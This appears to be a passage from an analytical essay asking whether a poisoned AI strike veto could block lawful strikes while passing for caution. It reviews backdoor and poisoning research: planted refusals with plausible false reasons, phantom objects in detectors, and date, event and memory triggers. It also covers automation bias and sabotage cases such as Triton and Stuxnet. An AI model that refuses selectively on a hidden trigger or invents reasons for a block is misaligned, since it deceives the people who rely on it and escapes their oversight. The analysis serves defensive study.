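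A refusal can also affect a decision made by another part of the system. In one of the team's demonstrations, a program used a language model to summarise job applications before selecting candidates. The poisoned model refused to summarise applications from graduates of one university, so the program rejected many of them while accepting otherwise identical applications from graduates of another. A strike check could be vulnerable in the same way if it relied on a language model to summarise intelligence reports and treated a missing summary as a reason to stop.

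At least one widely used model has refused requests selectively outside a poisoning experiment. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike ran the published model without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its app, and concluded that the refusals came from the weights. The model was capable of doing the work, since its written reasoning before a refusal often included a detailed plan for the task and sometimes pieces of code.

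CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in 27.2 percent when the request came from an industrial control system in Tibet. The company thinks the insecure code was probably unintended. Training in the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and this may have made its code worse. CrowdStrike does not make the same argument about the refusals. A deliberate content policy is at least as plausible an explanation for them, because Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

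The DeepSeek case therefore isn't evidence of a planted backdoor, but it does show that a released model can single out one group for refusal and still do its other work. A 45 percent refusal rate would protect a military target poorly, since more than half of the strikes would go ahead.

### Phantom objects

A veto that looks for red crosses or ambulances would use an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it finds and names it. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes the main ways to put a backdoor in one. The trigger can make the detector see an object that isn't there, give the wrong name to one object or to every object in the image, or overlook an object. In the paper's example of a false object, a self-driving car brakes for a person who isn't on the motorway. An attacker who wanted false vetoes would have no use for making the detector overlook objects,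 since missing a real ambulance would let an unlawful strike through.

In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) backdoored two common detectors to report phantom people, training each detector separately on two public photo collections. When the trigger was in the picture, the phantom appeared in 65 percent of trials in one of the four combinations and in 95 to 99.8 percent in the other three. The detectors' ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, and in one case it rose slightly.

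These backdoors needed a lot of poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training images, which would be 500 to 1,500 images in a curated set of 5,000 drone images. Once planted, though, such a backdoor can persist. Chan and colleagues found that further training on a different, clean set of images did not remove theirs.

The effect of a phantom ambulance would depend on the veto. A phantom marked with a red cross could be enough to make MinAI, the abort on board the weapon, stop the strike. Arkin's governor might instead move the release point or choose a smaller weapon, and block only if no option was acceptable. With an advisory tool, an officer who looked at the picture would see a box labelled "ambulance" around an empty patch of ground, so the attacker would do better to have the detector mislabel a real vehicle. A blurred truck could plausibly be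 an ambulance.

A weapon also sees its target in many successive frames, from changing distances and angles, while these experiments mostly counted results on single images. A phantom that appeared in one frame and vanished in the next might not block a strike if the software required several consecutive sightings. Zeng and colleagues' defence relies on a similar weakness. It distorts each image in many ways, restores it, and keeps only the objects that the detector finds repeatedly. This removed every phantom when the trigger was a printed pattern, but when the trigger was a picture of a toy ball, the phantom still appeared in 7 to 29 percent of trials.

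The trigger itself becomes less dependable outdoors. *BadDet+* reviews earlier work in which backdoors trained on artificial triggers carried over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs, and other work that instead used everyday objects, such as a T-shirt or a basketball, as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers can work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A small mark on a launcher might be clear in a drone's video but invisible to a missile's seeker in rain.

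Physical marks also give the attacker little control over timing. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of backdoors in traffic-sign recognition, notes that an ordinary physical trigger affects every system whose camera picks it up and stays active until someone removes it. An army that painted a protective mark on its launchers in peacetime would risk activating the backdoor whenever the other side tested its software on new surveillance images of them.

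### Dates, events and alert states

An attacker may want a veto to fail not only for certain targets but also at a certain time, such as the first night of a war. A model's weights contain no clock, so a date can work as a trigger only if it reaches the model through its input, perhaps as a time stamp on a report or a line of text giving today's date. A detector that receives only the pixels of an image couldn't respond to a date unless the software around it supplied one.

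Language models can respond to dates in their input. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) reviews the best-known example, the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, in which a model switched between harmless and harmful behaviour according to the year in its prompt. *Sleeper Cell* (2026) extended the idea to models that operate other software. Mahmoud and colleagues included similar conditions in their own tests, in which one model complied with harmful requests when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another gave dangerous advice to users in a particular country.

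A trigger based on events wouldn't need an explicit date. In 2024, Price and colleagues presented evidence that language models can tell past events from events after their training data ends. Such a model could in principle carry a backdoor that stays dormant until reports mention something too recent to be in that data. The backdoor would not activate in tests built from old reports, but it might activate in the first weeks of service, long before any war.

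In 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they call inductive backdoors. Huang and colleagues summarise the finding as broad generalisation from narrow fine-tuning, which makes hidden backdoors possible. A model used as a veto might extend a pattern from its training examples to a situation that none of them mentions. However, the attacker would have less control, because the model might extend the pattern in a way the attacker didn't intend.

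Other experiments compare different cues or remove the need for an attacker to supply one:

- *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested instructions hidden in the stored memory of AI agents, not in their weights. Instructions that waited for a time cue worked in 82 and 88 percent of cases on two models, compared with 12 percent for those that waited for the agent to use a certain tool. Combinations of two cues worked in 72 and 78 percent.
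- *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of a conversation as the trigger, so the backdoor could activate without anyone entering a special phrase. It activated in about 1 percent of short conversations and frequently in long ones, but some attempts failed even at the greatest length.
- *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) added a small piece of logic that held the backdoor back until it reached a set threshold. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 94 percent, and the attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time once active.

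According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, the last design depends on a component that keeps a persistent record of how often the trigger has appeared. A veto that assessed each strike afresh could not keep this record unless the attacker also changed the software around the model.

None of these experiments used a military alert state as the trigger, but an alert level could work like a date if the veto received it as part of its input. Matsuoka's broad definition covers this case, since a trigger can depend on the current request, stored memory, retrieved documents, or the settings and permissions of the software around the model. Testing the model alone could therefore miss a trigger that exists only in the full system at a wartime setting.

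The table compares the main options. Its entries on testing and wartime action are inferences, because nobody has published a test of these triggers on a strike veto.

| Trigger | Reliability | Exposure in peacetime tests | Attacker's task during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural feature of the target, such as its radar | High in laboratory tests, lower from new angles or in bad weather | High, if testers use real images of enemy equipment | None |
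| A mark added to the target | High in digital images, less certain outdoors | Low, if the mark stays off the vehicles until the war | Mark every vehicle and keep the marks visible |
| A date | High, if the model receives the date | Low, unless testers set the clock forward | None, but the war has to start on time |
| An event or alert state | Uncertain, since reports may describe the event in unexpected words | Moderate, because exercises simulate wars and alerts | None |
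| A target and a time together | Probably lower than either alone | Low, if the model really waits for both | None, or marking the vehicles |

A date trigger suits an attacker who plans to start the war and can choose the day. But the attacker may have to set the date while the model is being trained, perhaps years ahead, and postponing the invasion would waste the backdoor or expose it. A date alone also can't single out targets, so the veto would block every strike from that day on, and staff would soon stop relying on it. This might still be worth the effort if the attacker needed to block strikes only for the first few hours.

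Using a natural feature of the target as the trigger avoids the problem of relying on a date and requires no action in wartime. But the feature is also present in peacetime. Any serious test of a veto against a likely enemy would include pictures of that enemy's equipment, and a tester who saw the veto repeatedly block strikes on one brigade's launchers would have good reason to investigate.

Combining the two conditions could produce a veto that protects the brigade only after the war has begun. Matsuoka notes that combinations of conditions are especially hard to find by testing, because there are so many to try. But they are also hard to plant correctly. *MetaBackdoor* tried to combine a particular word with a minimum length of text, and simple training produced a backdoor that often responded to the word alone, even in short texts. A veto with the same fault would start protecting the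 brigade in peacetime, when testers would have time to discover it.

### What separates these experiments from a strike veto

The text experiments used triggers that are easy to recognise, such as a product name or a school subject. A missile brigade would be just as easy to recognise if an intelligence report named it. In an aerial image, two brigades with the same launcher may look identical, leaving a detector no way to distinguish them. A planted block tied to one brigade is therefore more plausible in a check that processes reports than in a weapon that senses only the final scene.

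The laboratory guards were also unusually accurate before they were tampered with. Llama Guard 4 raised almost no false alarms on the exam questions, so nearly all the false alarms that Huang and colleagues counted came from the poison. Military software makes many more errors even without tampering, as Maven did in snow. These errors would make a planted block somewhat harder to detect, but they would also make the backdoor less dependable, because a model that can't reliably recognise a launcher would also miss some triggers placed on one.

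Few researchers have tested planted false alarms in machinery that protects people or equipment. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) come fairly close in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, which studies a model that monitors a simulated power grid for faults. They define a backdoor that makes the model report a fault where none exists, much like a false veto, but they test only the reverse, in which the model misses a real fault.

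High success rates in separate experiments also don't show that a complete attack would work. Matsuoka warns against assuming that a rate measured in one setting will hold in another, or that demonstrating each step separately is the same as observing the full sequence. He studied a different danger, in which many AI agents turn destructive on a signal, and found no public case of the complete sequence up to 5 August 2026. A planted block depends on a similar series of steps: the poisoned data has to get into the right dataset, its effect has to survive later training, the model has to recognise the trigger in the field, and the people or software that receive the warning have to act on it.

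A commander may also try again. If each attempt faced an independent check that wrongly blocked 77.8 percent of strikes on the brigade, three attempts would all fail only 47 percent of the time. But runs of the same model on similar data are not independent, so a second missile with the same software would probably make the same mistake. The commander would gain much more from a different sensor or a person who could look at the site.

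## Why might a planted block be taken for caution?

Unlike most sabotage, which stops a machine from doing its job, a tampered veto that blocks a strike appears to be working, because a veto is meant to stop strikes. In the missile-launcher case, the officer sees the same message about a clinic that would appear if the clinic existed.

The argument that staff would mistake such a block for caution has four premises:

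1. Blocking is normal for a veto, so a single block isn't a sign of a fault.
2. A strike that never happens leaves little evidence of whether it would have been lawful.
3. The software can give a reason that fits the scene.
4. An officer who overrides a warning may have to answer for the outcome, while an officer who accepts it seldom does.

If all four claims hold, staff have little reason to doubt a planted block and some reason to leave it alone. Laboratory work on language models supports the claim about plausible reasons, and law and psychology support the claim about blame, but the evidence for each is separate and none of it comes from a real strike veto. The main objection is that commanders dislike refusals and tend to find out why they happened.

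### What a cancelled strike leaves behind

Somebody had to explain the deaths from the strike on the school in Minab, but a wrongly cancelled strike leaves only a log entry and, if the target can move, an empty depot. To show that the block was wrong, an investigator would have to establish what stood near the target at that minute, estimate how much civilian harm the strike would have caused, and judge whether that harm would have been excessive relative to the military gain. No formula settles the last question, so two careful officers with the same facts may disagree.

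Forces often lack those facts even for strikes they carry out. In *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha describes incomplete or delayed damage assessment as a persistent problem. She also notes that the law of war imposes no general duty to assess the damage after every attack. Officers will probably know even less about a strike they cancelled.

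Some evidence remains after a strike is blocked. A bunker will still be there next week, and even if a launcher has driven away, investigators can check the site where the software reported a clinic. A report of people near the target is harder to check, because a family walking past a depot would be gone within minutes. Only a saved image could show whether anyone had been there.

Staff also have other targets to deal with. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck a target about every 86 seconds on average. Planners had probably prepared many of those targets in advance, so they had more than 86 seconds for each. Still, a team working at that pace can replace a blocked target with the next one and may never ask about the clinic.

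### Refusals with believable reasons

Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, planted refusals in a language model's training data. They wanted the model to turn down ordinary requests and give plausible reasons, so that users would not notice anything abnormal. They had a second language model write a refusal to suit each question. For comparison, they also tried one stock refusal for every question.

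The tailored refusals looked much more natural than the stock refusal. Their perplexity was 3.68, slightly better than the 3.90 of the original answers, while the stock refusal scored 8.32. For relevance to the question, they scored 0.59, against 0.62 for the originals and 0.04 for the stock refusal. But on a third measure, which compares whole collections of text, they scored only 0.34, against 1 for the originals. A person reading one example at a time would therefore be less likely to notice them than a program that compared the full dataset with a clean one.

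Those scores are for the training examples, not the explanations the finished model gave users. A model trained on those examples would presumably refuse in a similar style, but a refusal can sound natural and still give a reason that proves wrong when someone checks it.

A year later, in *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a trigger to set off refusals of this kind. They required the model to give plausible explanations so that users would not notice the tampering. They trained BLOOM, an open model, on instructions in 12 languages and poisoned a fifth of the Spanish and Indonesian examples, about 3.3 percent of the whole set. When the trigger appeared, the model refused more than 80 percent of requests in English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. The team had not altered the training data in those languages, so an inspector who read only the English examples would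 have found nothing wrong.

He and colleagues note that, when refusing, a model often apologises for not answering and then answers anyway. A strike check that reported a clinic and then cleared the target would confuse its users and might well make them suspicious. The team's success rate also counts refusals without measuring whether people believed them.

Later experiments on planted refusals, such as the poisoned safety guard that blocked questions about law, mostly made the refusals more selective. That guard returned only a label, so it didn't need to give a false reason for blocking. A planted block would be easy to disguise in the same way if a veto reported only "protected site". If the veto also had to show the building, its coordinates and the source of the record, staff would have something to check. Written reasoning could also expose a refusal, as it did with DeepSeek-R1.

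A false veto is also more likely to go unnoticed when it fits what the user already believes about the site. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl argues that errors are likely to be missed when a system's output matches the reader's assumptions. Her example is a civilian with a disability whom software flags as a threat because they walk unusually. Similarly, a false report of a clinic at the edge of a town would not surprise officers, who expect to find clinics in towns, but a report of one in the middle of a salt flat would.

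### How much one block reveals

A short calculation shows how far this depends on the place. Suppose that a force puts the chance that someone has tampered with its veto to protect a certain brigade at 1 percent, and that a tampered veto would block 95 percent of strikes on that brigade. Let h be the share of the same strikes that an honest veto would block. After one block, the chance of tampering is

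P(tampered | block) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × h)

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 forces have a tampered veto. Each force orders one strike on a launcher beside a hospital, where an honest veto blocks half of such strikes. The tampered vetoes block 95 strikes and the honest ones block 4,950. Only 95 of the 5,045 blocks, or 1.9 percent, come from tampered vetoes. Since 1 percent of all the vetoes are tampered, a block beside a hospital gives the commander almost no evidence of tampering.

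In open desert, where an honest veto blocks 2 percent of strikes, honest vetoes produce only 198 blocks, while tampered ones still produce 95, or 32 percent of all blocks. The table adds two settings in between. Its last column shows how many more strikes tampering would stop out of every 100 on the brigade.

| Setting | Honest veto blocks | Chance of tampering after one block | Extra strikes stopped per 100 |
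|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a hospital | 50% | 1.9% | 45 |
| Town centre | 20% | 4.6% | 75 |
| Edge of a town | 10% | 8.8% | 85 |
| Open desert | 2% | 32% | 93 |

All these rates are invented, and the results depend heavily on the starting estimate. If the force puts the chance of tampering at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a block in the desert raises it only to about 4.5 percent. With either estimate, a block in the desert is stronger evidence of tampering than a block beside the hospital. A block beside the hospital could not raise the chance above 2 percent, even if a tampered veto blocked every strike there.

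The last column shows how much the attacker gives up for this concealment. A planted block is hardest to spot where a genuine veto would often have stopped the strike anyway, so the backdoor prevents the fewest additional strikes there. A commander who kept all launchers next to hospitals would gain little from a backdoor, and would also be breaking the law of armed conflict by using the hospitals as shields. The attacker gains most in unpopulated areas, where each block looks suspicious.

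An unreliable veto narrows that difference. If snow or dust raised the honest block rate in the desert from 2 to 10 percent, the probability of tampering after one block would fall from 32 to 8.8 percent. The start of a war could have a similar effect. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that training data can quickly lose its value once fighting begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Engineers would therefore expect odd results in the first days of a war, which is also when an attacker would most want to use a planted block.

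### Who answers for an override

An officer who suspects that the clinic does not exist but can't prove it still has a reason to accept the warning. If the strike goes ahead and the clinic is real, the officer will have ignored a logged warning. Accepting a false warning lets a launcher escape, but the officer can cite the warning to justify the decision.

The legal rules reinforce this difference because they regulate attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), this duty covers the software as well as its operator, and its purpose is to stop forces from attacking civilians by mistake. There is no matching duty to avoid cancelling a lawful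 strike by mistake. On Wolf's reasoning, the law sometimes requires precautions built around the AI system itself. A working machine veto might count as one, and an officer who bypassed it would then need a good explanation.

The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, which a computer's output may inform but not replace. It worries about officers who become a "human rubber stamp" by launching attacks on the strength of a machine's output alone. An officer who cancels every strike that the software flags has also stopped exercising judgement, but this attracts much less legal concern because no civilian dies as a result. The ICRC also suggests building tools that recognise protective emblems and alert forces to them, and a planted block would exploit this kind of tool.

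None of this makes an override unlawful. As Ezekannagha explains in the Lieber Institute article, US military guidance requires commanders to assess the available information in good faith, but not to accept every AI recommendation, and it allows for how little time they may have before a target moves. An officer who approved the strike after seeing bare ground in the drone video where the clinic should be would have a strong defence. But Ezekannagha also asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use a system designed to reduce uncertainty could fall short of the good-faith standard. She is writing about software that recommends attacks on enemy artillery. Commanders would presumably feel more pressure to heed software that warns of a clinic.

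Officers also have to defend such a decision without knowing how the model works, which makes it hard to explain to an inquiry why the model was wrong. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes commanders who are responsible for AI recommendations from systems they did not build.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad. If the spared launcher kills 20 soldiers the next day, few people will blame the officer who heeded the warning as much as they would if the strike had killed 20 patients in a clinic.

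### Experiments on machine advice

The best recent experiment suggests that many soldiers would not defer to a planted warning. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. As with a machine veto, the advice came after the person had decided.

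In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those trials include many in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. By either measure, most people who had already decided did not change their minds because of bad advice.

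The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. This figure may not reflect deep distrust. It is based on 516 trials, about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it may include many cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

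An important difference between the experiment and a planted block is that participants in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the AI was wrong. The researchers left out the harder rounds, where one feature was hidden, because nobody could have verified the advice. An officer who reads that there is a clinic behind a tree line is in a situation more like the harder rounds. The participants also faced no inquiry if they ignored the advice and turned out to be wrong.

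Two other findings make a backdoored veto look more dangerous. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. A backdoored model can pass extensive testing, so the people who vouch for it may sincerely believe it is safe. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. People would come to trust a tampered veto in the same way if it were right about every target except the ones it was designed to protect.

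Evidence from civilian work favours the sceptics. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Targeting officers are experts with a lot at stake, so the danger is probably lower than the high rates among online workers suggest.

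Soldiers under stress can also wrongly reject what a machine tells them. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the reading. A crew in that state of mind would have ignored a planted warning too. But the case gives armed forces good reason to teach officers to take warnings about civilians seriously.

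### Military lawyers and the red card

Armed forces were used to hearing objections long before any came from software. Breaking Defense (2021) quotes General Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, recalling that the command's lawyer in Afghanistan "always got a say" in life-and-death decisions, and that the discussions usually took some time. He doubted that a future war of missiles and robot swarms would leave even 30 seconds for them. If he is right, software will take over part of the lawyer's role in decisions made too quickly for anyone to question it.

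In US forces, though, military lawyers advise on strikes but cannot veto them. Hvylya's *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, which draws on reporting by The Economist, quotes a former American commander as saying that lawyers explain the consequences of a strike rather than forbid it. An advisory machine check has about the same authority. A binding check would have more power over a strike than any American military lawyer, which is one reason to expect commanders to resist it.

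The subject of a warning also affects how seriously officers take it. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) discusses a speech in which General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, considered it proper for military leaders to address whether they can do something, but not whether they should. A report of a protected site concerns whether they can, because the law may forbid the strike. An officer could dismiss such a report less easily than a machine's warning that the strike is unwise.

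The closest human equivalent of a binding veto is the "red card" in coalition air campaigns, which Jacobsen and Andersen (2019) describe in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, drawing on interviews with Danish officers. A central US headquarters assigns a target to an allied jet, and a team from the jet's country must approve the target before the jet may strike. According to a summary by Utrecht University, the red card holder works with legal and intelligence experts and applies a national mandate, which details what that country's forces may do. The team asks whether it is allowed, able and willing to strike the target.

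Because of the last question, a coalition headquarters has to accept some refusals of strikes that its own lawyers would approve. Its staff are used to this and might not question one more blocked target. In that respect, the red card supports the view that a planted block could pass for ordinary caution.

In other respects a red card is much easier to deal with than a tampered machine veto. The headquarters knows which country refused, can telephone the person responsible, and can often predict the refusal from the country's mandate. It can also offer the target to another country's aircraft, whereas a tampered veto shared across the coalition would block every aircraft. An enemy could in theory recruit a red card holder to protect its launchers, but that person would have to keep persuading a team of lawyers and analysts who could see the same evidence. Colleagues could also ask informally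 why the person kept objecting to strikes on one brigade, which they could not do with a model.

### Why commanders might notice anyway

Commanders usually object to refusals. Deptula (2023), in *Gen Deptula Remarks for National Security Law Conference*, warned that "burdensome and onerous policy and bureaucracy" could threaten victory. Deptula, the main planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, credited its speed partly to broad authority and rules of engagement that were not too restrictive. He did not object to legal advice itself, and counted the lawyer in his planning cell among the advantages. An officer with these views would probably tolerate a veto only if it came with good reasons, and would otherwise try to get rid of it.

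US forces in 2026 seem more impatient than overly cautious. Hvylya published the former commander's remarks alongside the judgement that the safeguards on a commander's decisions have weakened, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike on Minab. An attacker would take a considerable risk by relying on such people to accept a vague message about a clinic.

A planted block is also more likely to be questioned when the target is valuable. Commanders have little reason to investigate a blocked strike on an empty truck, but a mobile missile launcher left intact may kill their own soldiers within the hour. The attacker wants to protect the targets that the other side most wants to hit, so somebody will question the blocks that matter most to the attacker. An officer could check one by sending a drone over the site or calling the Red Cross.

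Checking the veto's stated reason reveals far more about tampering than the block itself. Suppose an honest veto would report a non-existent clinic at the depot in 1 percent of strikes, and a tampered one in 95 percent. Once the drone has shown that there is no clinic, the chance of tampering rises from 1 percent to about 49 percent. If the honest software invented a clinic in 10 percent of strikes, the chance would rise only to 8.8 percent. The check can't expose tampering when the software cites a real hospital, because the reason is then true even though an honest veto would have allowed the strike.

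The objection therefore gives good reason to think that someone would notice a false veto, but less reason to think they would recognise it as planted. The officer who finds bare ground where the clinic should be will probably first suspect an old list or a misread image, since both are common. That officer may override the warning and report a software fault. The strike would then go ahead an hour late, by which time the launcher may have left, and the backdoor would remain in place.

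Frequent blocks would be harder to mistake for caution, particularly if someone compared them across many strikes. They would also give an impatient commander a reason to switch the veto off, ending the attacker's advantage. An attacker who understood this would use the backdoor sparingly, perhaps only in the first few hours of a war, and accept that most of the brigade's launchers would be unprotected after that.

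## Has sabotage passed for ordinary failure before?

When a machine behaves oddly, its operators usually suspect a fault before an enemy. Several documented acts of sabotage went unrecognized partly because of this, some for years. None involved a strike veto, so they are only analogies for a backdoored one.

### Triton

The closest case took place at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Like a machine veto, the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, were built to stop an operation. They scanned for dangerous conditions and, when enough of them detected one, shut the process down automatically.

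In June 2017, a controller shut down part of the complex for no obvious reason. According to E&E News, which reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents, everything seemed to be working normally, and the plant restarted. In August the safety system stopped part of the plant again, though control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time engineers looked beyond the controllers and found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Investigators then found the malware now known as Triton on at least six controllers.

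Schneider is usually said to have blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical fault. That account comes from Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the response. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) includes both his account and Schneider's reply. The company says the customer removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had erased their memory, so nobody could tell whether an attack had caused the failure. Schneider says it found no fault and returned the parts. It also says it had nobody on site to review the controllers, but E&E News reports that Schneider specialists ran tests there.

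The public record doesn't settle who misjudged what, but both sides agree that nobody recognised the June shutdown as an attack, and the intruders had about two more months in the network. If Schneider is right, the plant restarted without an explanation for the shutdown.

The attackers did not intend the shutdowns. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, US prosecutors allege that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from protecting the refinery while it appeared to work normally. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the discovery to bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigating that shutdown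 exposed the intruders.

The attackers learned from the first failure. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, an early version of Triton caused a shutdown within minutes. Weeks later they installed a version tailored to the exact controller model. It copied itself to other controllers within hours, but then a safety feature shut down the plant. After that second failure, the attackers broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded.

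Triton was therefore built to keep a safety system from stopping a dangerous process, whereas a planted block stops something that should go ahead. The two accidental shutdowns are a closer match for false vetoes. After the first, the staff looked for a broken part, which gives some support to the view that planted blocks would pass unnoticed. The second is some evidence against that view because it prompted a search of the whole network, but it also left the plant down for more than a week, a far greater disruption than one cancelled strike.

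The controllers also stopped without reporting a false cause, so staff at Petro Rabigh had an unexplained event to investigate. But the officer in the missile-launcher case has a report of a clinic, which looks like an explanation.

Triton's bugs exposed it because they triggered the safe response, the opposite of what the attackers needed. But in a veto that blocks whenever it is unsure, buggy tampering might just cause more blocks.

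### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The control-system specialist Langner (2013) shows in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that it contained two attacks. The earlier and more complex one also targeted a protective system.

Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a special system to keep production going. When one began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the rest, and other valves released any excess gas pressure this caused. Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran these valves and waited for a rare combination of plant conditions. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and alarms. Meanwhile, it raised the pressure by closing valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out.

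The malware monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop before it wrecked them. Langner infers that its makers wanted the rotors to wear out early, because destroying hundreds at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

The second attack, introduced in 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. Langner found replayed readings only in the first attack, although many accounts say they hid the second as well. In the second, the malware suspended the controller's normal program, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value.

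Sabotage at Natanz could pass for ordinary failure largely because the plant's equipment was poor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, so about 220 failures in three months would have been unremarkable. Iran replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010. That was far too many to be routine, but Albright and colleagues considered bad components and poor assembly as possible causes as well as Stuxnet. Stuxnet's effect is still uncertain, partly because nobody has published how many controllers it infected.

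The operation was discovered through its software, not through the broken centrifuges. Someone had uploaded a sample of the early version to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. In 2010 a small Belarusian firm came across the later version, which was far more conspicuous because it spread by itself, using stolen certificates and previously unknown flaws in Windows. That November, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. It is not publicly known when the engineers at Natanz first suspected sabotage.

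A veto that often raises false alarms would hide blocks triggered by a backdoor in the same way. But Stuxnet's first attack had to falsify the sensor readings because accurate readings would have shown the pressure rising. A tampered veto doesn't alter the drone's video, so anyone who looks at it can see that there is no clinic.

### A calculation that went wrong on one condition

An older piece of malware, fast16, comes closer to a backdoor with a trigger. It dates from 2005 and altered the results of high-precision calculation software, but the security company SentinelOne did not publish the first account of it until April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

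Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the malware looked for simulations of high explosives in two engineering programs and interfered only when the simulated material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and passes 30 only when an implosion bomb compresses it. Engineers who used the same programs for other work would have received correct answers.

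Fast16 also spread between computers so that a whole facility would produce equivalent wrong results. If a physicist repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine, the wrong result would have seemed to be confirmed. A commander who sends a second missile with the same tampered software faces the same problem.

Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran as the likely target, but nobody has confirmed this. It is also not known what the victims believed or whether they lost any time. The public did not learn of the malware for more than 20 years, though a government that found it earlier might have kept quiet. The case is good evidence that a state could build selective sabotage two decades ago, but weaker evidence that selective sabotage works.

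A wrong simulation result is also harder to check than a report of a clinic, because few people know what the density inside an exploding bomb should be.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it, and they had many of its machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The German service sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story, based on the CIA's internal history of the operation.

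Customers believed they were buying from a neutral country, and some kept buying after they grew suspicious. Argentina concluded during the Falklands War of 1982 that someone was reading its messages, but a company representative persuaded it that its main machines were still secure. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. According to the CIA's history, Iran resumed buying almost immediately afterwards.

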